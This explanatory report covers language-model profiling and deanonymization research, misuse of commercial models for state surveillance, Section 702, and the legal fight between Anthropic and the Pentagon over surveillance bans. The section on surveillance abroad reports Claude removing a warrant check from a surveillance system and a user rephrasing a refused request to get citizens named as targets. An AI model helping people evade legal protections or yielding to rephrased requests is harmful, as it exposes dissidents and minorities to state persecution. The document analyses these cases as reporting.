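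*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing, using comments by 520 real Reddit users. People first labeled traits such as age, sex, location and income from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model tested, named the right trait on its first guess about 85 percent of the time and within three guesses about 95 percent of the time. By the paper's estimate, human labelers cost 100 times as much and took 240 times as long. The scores cover only traits that the labelers had already worked out from the comments, so they don't measure how often a model could profile a random user. Just Security cites other studies in which models accurately inferred political ideology from text that did not state it.

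Models can also connect a pseudonym to a real person. Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on accounts whose owners they already knew. One test matched users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In the best result from all their tests, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. The researchers could check the LinkedIn matches because those users had publicly connected their own accounts. Such people may leave more clues than someone trying to hide.

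*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports a smaller test on interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The test linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. Scientists who describe their research are easy to look up, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. But it shows that deleting names, one of the safeguards in the 2024 framework, can fail to keep people anonymous.

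If 90 percent of proposed matches are correct, one in ten identifies the wrong person, who may not know about the match. The problem grows when analysts search a large population for a rare trait. If a data set covers a million people, 1,000 of whom are planning to block a road, a model that classifies each group with 95 percent accuracy would flag 950 of the planners. It would also flag 5 percent of the other 999,000 people, which is 49,950. Fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged would be planning to block a road.

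A model's stated confidence does not solve this. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. Analysts may trust the output anyway, and an official may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. A person who is wrongly flagged could be put on a watchlist, face extra questioning at the border or have an immigration application refused.

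Nobody has shown that the Pentagon has used a language model to analyze purchased data about Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to do so, according to a *New York Times* report that Bang and Gallagher summarize, and Anthropic's refusal became part of the dispute between the two.

### Surveillance abroad with commercial models

The clearest evidence that security services use language models to monitor critics comes from outside the United States. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company had shut down, including several in which people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance.

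In Mali, a single consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to write the software for a surveillance system, Lakana 360. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the system to get around this requirement. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with programming but left the system running, because a different AI model on local machines writes the dossiers.

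The Chinese cases involved more analysis. One operator ran what Anthropic believes was a government-aligned intelligence desk, and used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, members of Falun Gong and leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Anthropic says a single office was doing work that had once required many teams of analysts. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A local state security bureau also asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, Canada.

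Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it tied, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software. Separately, Anthropic banned an account it linked to a commercial surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating.

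OpenAI has reported similar cases. In February 2025 it banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One of them wanted help planning a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people whom police considered high-risk.

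These accounts come from the companies that sell the models, and outsiders cannot inspect the underlying chats. Anthropic's confidence in its findings varied. For example, it had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Outside evidence supports one case, since journalists at Forbidden Stories had described the surveillance vendor's products in 2023.

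The reports are mainly useful as evidence that commercial models already routinely do the tasks critics worry about, such as scoring posts by political leaning and picking people to watch. They don't show how accurate the resulting profiles were. They also reveal little about American agencies, because the companies were looking for customers who broke their rules, and an agency doesn't break the rules by doing something its contract allows. The cases did not require Anthropic's most advanced models. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without greatly changing whom governments target. He also said some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic obstructed them.

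### Bills to end warrantless purchases

Congress came closest to stopping the purchases in April 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have barred federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same information, and the Senate never took it up.

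The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would limit data purchases and change foreign intelligence surveillance. It was still pending when Just Security reviewed the bills in 2026. Neither bill focuses on AI, but both would restrict the data available for AI to analyze. If the military could not buy phone location data without a warrant, it would have fewer records for a language model to connect.

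In March 2026 Wyden also wrote to the chief executives of Anthropic and three rival companies, asking whether they prohibited government customers from using their products to analyze commercial data such as locations and browsing records. He named the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection among the other agencies that had bought such data.

### The fight over Section 702

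The purchase bills have become tied to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to let the government target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, as Goitein (2026) explains in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*. Goitein directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group. Under the law, agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the targets' communications. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI and other agencies can search the collected messages for information about Americans without a warrant.

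Section 702 raises a separate legal question from purchases, because companies must comply and the targets are foreign. But in both cases the government can read Americans' information without asking a judge to approve a search of the person concerned. Reformers also see the renewal of Section 702 as their best opportunity, since Congress has to vote on it periodically. In March 2026 a coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), made the link to AI explicit. Through Demand Progress, groups in the campaign have asked Congress to require a warrant, with reasonable exceptions, before officials read Americans' communications found by searching for those people, and to end purchases of sensitive data that would otherwise require legal process.

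Supporters of renewing Section 702 stress its value to intelligence. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702 information, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, warning that losing the law would increase the risk to American forces. Wyden, who wants changes to the law, also called it "undeniably a useful tool" in a Senate speech in April 2026.

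The two sides disagree about whether the FBI's internal controls are enough. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell about 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which draws on government statistics. But the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 5,518 searches in 2024, an increase that the intelligence director's office described as slight. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in 2024, but the FBI still approves its own searches.

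Congress failed to settle the matter in spring 2026. According to Demand Progress, 42 House Democrats joined 192 Republicans in late April to advance a renewal without a warrant requirement, but the Senate blocked it. Congress then agreed on a 45-day extension, and in June the House rejected another renewal, 218 to 198. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the standoff to privacy and to a dispute over the future of the intelligence director's office.

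Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued. A special court approves the program's rules for a year at a time, and the law lets collection run until the current approval expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on March 17, 2027. Companies must keep handing over data until then.

In November the intelligence director, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner,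 nevertheless backed renewal during the outgoing session. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups objected that Congress would be skipping a proper debate, and again asked it to stop agencies buying data from brokers.

On December 7, dozens of House members from both parties urged their leaders to keep Section 702 out of any must-pass bill and hold a separate vote on it, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026). Even if Congress lets Section 702 expire for good, the military could keep buying Americans' data, because those purchases do not depend on it.

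## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows. Within a week, the Pentagon had formally named the company a supply chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defense work. The surveillance part of the dispute was about whether the military could use Claude to analyze purchased data on Americans, such as phone locations and browsing records. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on how the government treated Anthropic, but neither had to decide whether the surveillance would be legal.

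### The contract and its two bans

The public knows the terms mainly through Anthropic's lawsuits. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin listed the undisputed facts. U.S. intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

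Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they let users analyze foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude to do, so both bans depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything. If an analyst had broken the surveillance ban, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

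### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools. The Pentagon would agree only if Anthropic dropped all its restrictions and accepted "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then traded emails and draft contract language from early December to early March.

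On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. He did so in a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order left Michael less room to make an exception for one supplier.

The emails stayed polite, but the disagreement was becoming public. Later in January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and news stories began describing the talks, citing people familiar with them. Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the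 department. The government did not dispute her account.

Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later said the two threats were inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

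Amodei answered in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted.

### The argument over purchased data

By the last days of the talks, the dispute over the surveillance ban had narrowed to data that the government buys. Most accounts of that stage rest on anonymous sources. In March 2026 the *New York Times*, citing people briefed on the negotiations, reported that the Pentagon wanted to be able to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk, such as phone locations and web browsing. Anthropic, the paper said, was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that contains Section 702, but wanted a legally binding promise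 that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data, which the Pentagon would not give.

If the report is right, Anthropic was willing to help with court-supervised surveillance, but not with the analysis of purchases that no judge reviews.

Axios, citing an unnamed source, reported that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation. According to the source, the deal would have required the company to allow analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial information from data brokers.

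The technology news site The Information published a leaked memo that Amodei had written to employees on February 27. He wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which he thought matched the use that worried Anthropic most. He later apologized for the memo's tone, which was harsh about the Pentagon and OpenAI. Michael objected publicly that Anthropic's wording would have blocked ordinary work with public information, such as looking people up on LinkedIn.

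Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the existing laws and policies that restrict military surveillance of Americans. Anthropic replied that the new language came with legal terms that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

A single phrase might determine whether an analyst with a list of phones from a political rally could ask Claude to identify the owners and summarize their posts. Because the Pentagon treats data for sale as publicly available, a promise to obey existing surveillance law would not stop an analyst who had an authorized purpose. A ban on "mass surveillance" might, but the Pentagon could argue that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. A ban on analyzing bulk purchased data would leave much less room for argument. It could also block harmless tasks, as Michael complained, but the two sides could have written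 exceptions for recruiting or background checks if that had been the only difficulty.

### The posts and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

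Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration cut off Claude, and Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

On March 4 the company received formal notice of the designations, which the Pentagon made under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2011 and covers the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That same morning, after seeing Anthropic's latest draft, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

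Anthropic had to sue twice. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which generally cannot hear other kinds of new cases, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains. Anthropic brought its other claims in the federal trial court in San Francisco, where the case went to Lin.

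### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon initially responded that Anthropic's concern about surveillance was unfounded. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on February 26 that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* also reports that the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

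The Pentagon's larger argument was about control. Elected leaders and their appointees answer to voters and courts for how the military behaves, while a company's executives do not. Hegseth argued that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As examples, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Anthropic denied having objected to that operation, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to stop anything.

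Some outsiders sided with the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, asked on X whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product, which leaves commanders uncertain what it will do.

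The argument that the military, rather than its supplier, should control how it uses AI is strong for operations abroad, where a commander may have minutes to act and cannot ask a supplier for permission. It is weaker for surveillance, because a ban on sifting commercial data about Americans would not leave a unit without a tool in battle, and an analyst who needs an exception can usually wait a day. The claim that mass surveillance is already illegal also depends on how "mass surveillance" is defined, since the agencies maintain that buying bulk data is lawful.

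### Anthropic's case

In the emails that Lin quoted, Anthropic told Michael that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei's February 26 statement gave the example of purchased records, which AI can assemble into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He added that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

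Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about U.S. persons than the user intended, a technical concern that got less attention. A model working through thousands of documents may include a neighbor's records that a person searching by hand would notice were outside the search.

Amodei told CBS News that drawing these lines was really a job for Congress, but that Congress moves slowly. He also offered, more than once, to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one. That offer answers much of the complaint about a veto, because a supplier does not control a customer who can leave, though moving software out of classified systems takes months.

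Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, the military AI program that Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. He said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he did for Google in 2018, and he thought Anthropic's two limits were reasonable. In court, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supported the company (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

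A contract is still a poor substitute for a statute. Anthropic could not detect a breach, could have relaxed its terms at any time and had no say over other companies' models. Its strongest argument against the Pentagon's refusal was that a department with no interest in analyzing Americans' data in bulk gives up little by promising not to. The Pentagon's reply is that it would have given up the principle that lawful decisions belong to the government, and the rule Hegseth had just set for every other supplier.

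### Lin's rulings in California

On March 26, 2026, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2011 law until a court decides the whole case. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to another supplier. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes a passage in which Lin found evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic "for criticizing the government's contracting position in the press".

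Her final ruling, on August 27, went further. It relied heavily on a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. By summer the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

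Lin concluded that the Pentagon had stopped trusting Anthropic because of the company's public speech. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that went beyond the law, and rose again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same two bans for two years, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until the argument became public. The government also had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this, and held that its actions violated the First Amendment.

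She also found that the government violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process, which requires notice and a fair hearing before the government takes something away, because it barred the company without giving it a chance to respond. The designation also failed under the 2011 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, had made a similar point, calling the statute's terms "espionage verbs", and Just Security argued that the designation exceeded both laws.

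The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found only bare statements that none were available. Although the Pentagon's regulations call for its intelligence chief to write a risk assessment, Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors drop Anthropic altogether.

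Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had either taken no part or taken only interim steps. She also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On April 8, a three-judge panel in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran. This designation therefore stayed in force for most of the year, while Lin's injunction blocked the other.

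Anthropic told the court in its brief that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems", according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). At the argument on May 19, two of the three judges seemed unpersuaded by this point. Gregory Katsas worried that an AI model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

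The judges divided the same way on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic limits Claude's use through training as well as contract terms. Katsas wrote that the trained restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as it needed.

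Katsas rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, he found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and had given it a fair chance to respond. On free speech, he accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but not that the advocacy had caused the exclusion. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that talks continued after Amodei's January essay, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because he thought the post was mainly about the contract.

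Henderson dissented on the ground that the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, and so did not reach the free speech question.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The 2011 law covers what "an adversary" may do and ends its list of threats with "or otherwise subvert". The 2018 law covers what "any person" may do and ends its list with "or otherwise manipulate". The newer wording more easily fits an American company that openly builds limits into its product, though some lawyers still consider that reading a stretch. Both lists begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind throughout. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. A broad reading could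 also cover nearly every AI company, since they all train models to refuse some requests.

The statutes do not explain the rest of the disagreement, because the First Amendment and the right to due process are the same in both courts. The judges drew different conclusions from the same few weeks. Amodei's statement of February 26 rejected the contract term and publicly criticized the government, and the announcement came the next day. Katsas treated the statement as the end of a negotiation, and Lin treated it as speech the government wanted to punish. Katsas's chronology is good evidence that the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's general views on AI safety, but it does less to explain why Michael's memo counted the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk.

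The two cases also involved different actions. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an order to contractors that the government could not defend. Because these measures reached so far beyond military computers, it was easier to infer that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers, an area where judges usually defer to the military.

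Lin and Katsas also disagreed about some of the facts, or at least about how much they mattered. Lin examined the main example of Claude refusing government work, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Katsas thought such refusals showed that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with official work, whatever the company's motives.

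Neither court was asked to decide whether the Pentagon may lawfully run an AI model over purchased data about Americans. Lin recorded Anthropic's view that the law had fallen behind but did not rule on it, and Katsas only had to ask whether the Pentagon considered its contract term essential. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy the same records and analyze them with another company's model.

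### After the rulings

The Pentagon removed Claude while the lawsuits continued. On March 5 its chief information officer gave all parts of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, and the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using them. This included its use of Claude in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses to find and track targets.

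On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington.

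Anthropic has kept working with the government on other projects. In April it briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" at the White House. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos at about the same time. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

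## The Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies

On February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. By May, eight companies, including OpenAI, had such agreements. OpenAI accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", much the same wording Anthropic had refused, and then negotiated a limit on surveillance that mentions purchased data. The Pentagon has published no terms for the other seven.

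### OpenAI's first wording

The public knows the terms of OpenAI's agreement from the company's web post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes parts of the contract. The post rules out three uses of OpenAI's technology, which it calls "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* called this perplexing, because the first two seemed to be the demands that had just ended Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon.

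The contract was weaker than the red lines. For intelligence work, it required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives. The only sentence specifically about monitoring barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Monitoring that needs a supervisor's approval is arguably constrained, so the ban may not cover it. Records for sale may not count as private, because the Pentagon's manual treats anything the public can buy as publicly available. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" may also limit the ban to what existing rules already forbid.

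OpenAI's staff described the contract as stricter than that. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the contract did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans bought from brokers, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". Barak may have been relying on what the Pentagon said in the talks, but the published text did not mention purchased data. Mulligan's claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Pentagon agencies have acknowledged such purchases and consider them lawful.

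### Protest and a quick amendment

Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter against the Pentagon's demands, according to Townhall, a conservative news site. Critics outside the companies attacked the vague wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. On March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had negotiated additions to the agreement, which The Intercept (2026) described as a response to the criticism. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, similarly said in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

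The protest did not stop the deal, but it led to new clauses within days. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

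### What the new wording covers

The amendment directly addresses purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks reportedly broke down. If the press accounts are right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on Monday something close to what it had refused Anthropic on Friday. One difference is that OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

If an analyst with a list of phones from a political rally asked an OpenAI model to identify the owners, that would be deliberate tracking with commercially acquired information, which the clause forbids on a plain reading. Pentagon lawyers could reply that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, and that buying data is legal. That reading would give the words on purchased data almost no effect, and courts generally avoid reading a contract in a way that makes part of it meaningless.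 But a court would probably consider the question only if OpenAI or the Pentagon sued the other.

The wording is weaker on incidental collection, meaning information about Americans that turns up while someone is looking for something else. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" seem to exclude it from the restrictions. If an Army unit asked a model to summarize every online post about its base, the summary might name people planning a vigil at the gate. The unit would not have set out to monitor them, and the published clauses would not require it to delete their names. The clauses also cover only U.S. persons and nationals, so they would not protect a foreign student at the vigil.

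OpenAI said the Pentagon had separately "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services under the contract. According to OpenAI's post, work for those agencies would need "a new agreement", but Altman wrote on X, in a post that Townhall quoted, that it would need "a follow-on modification to our contract", which may be much easier to add. The assurance also does not obviously cover military investigators outside the intelligence agencies, such as the Navy's criminal investigative service. The FBI and ICE are not part of the Pentagon, so its promises do not bind them.

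The agreement covers classified systems, but the data that brokers sell is usually unclassified. OpenAI did not say in its post whether the same limits apply to its models on the Pentagon's unclassified networks.

### Who could catch a breach

OpenAI is better placed to notice misuse than Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls, and that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government. It said it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests.

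OpenAI gave no details on how much classified activity its staff would see or how accurate the classifiers are. Enforcing this ban automatically would be difficult because it depends on the user's intent and the target's legal status. A request to summarize the posts of 300 accounts looks much the same whether the owners live in Ohio or abroad.

OpenAI said that, "as with any contract", it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. It mentioned no outside audit and no duty to tell Congress or the people affected. If OpenAI ended the contract, it could no longer see what the Pentagon does, and the Pentagon could move the work to another supplier. The treatment of Anthropic gives any company a further reason to hesitate before a public dispute.

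OpenAI also said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but names the surveillance laws and the executive order without specifying a version. Other parts of the contract may specify one.

### Eight companies on classified networks

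On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified information "for lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) shortened the phrase to "for lawful use" in its press release.

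The announcement did not define the phrase or include any contract terms. The Pentagon listed warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (office work and administration) among the purposes, which covers most of what the department does, so "operational" may not be much narrower than Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, at least until someone brought a case in court.

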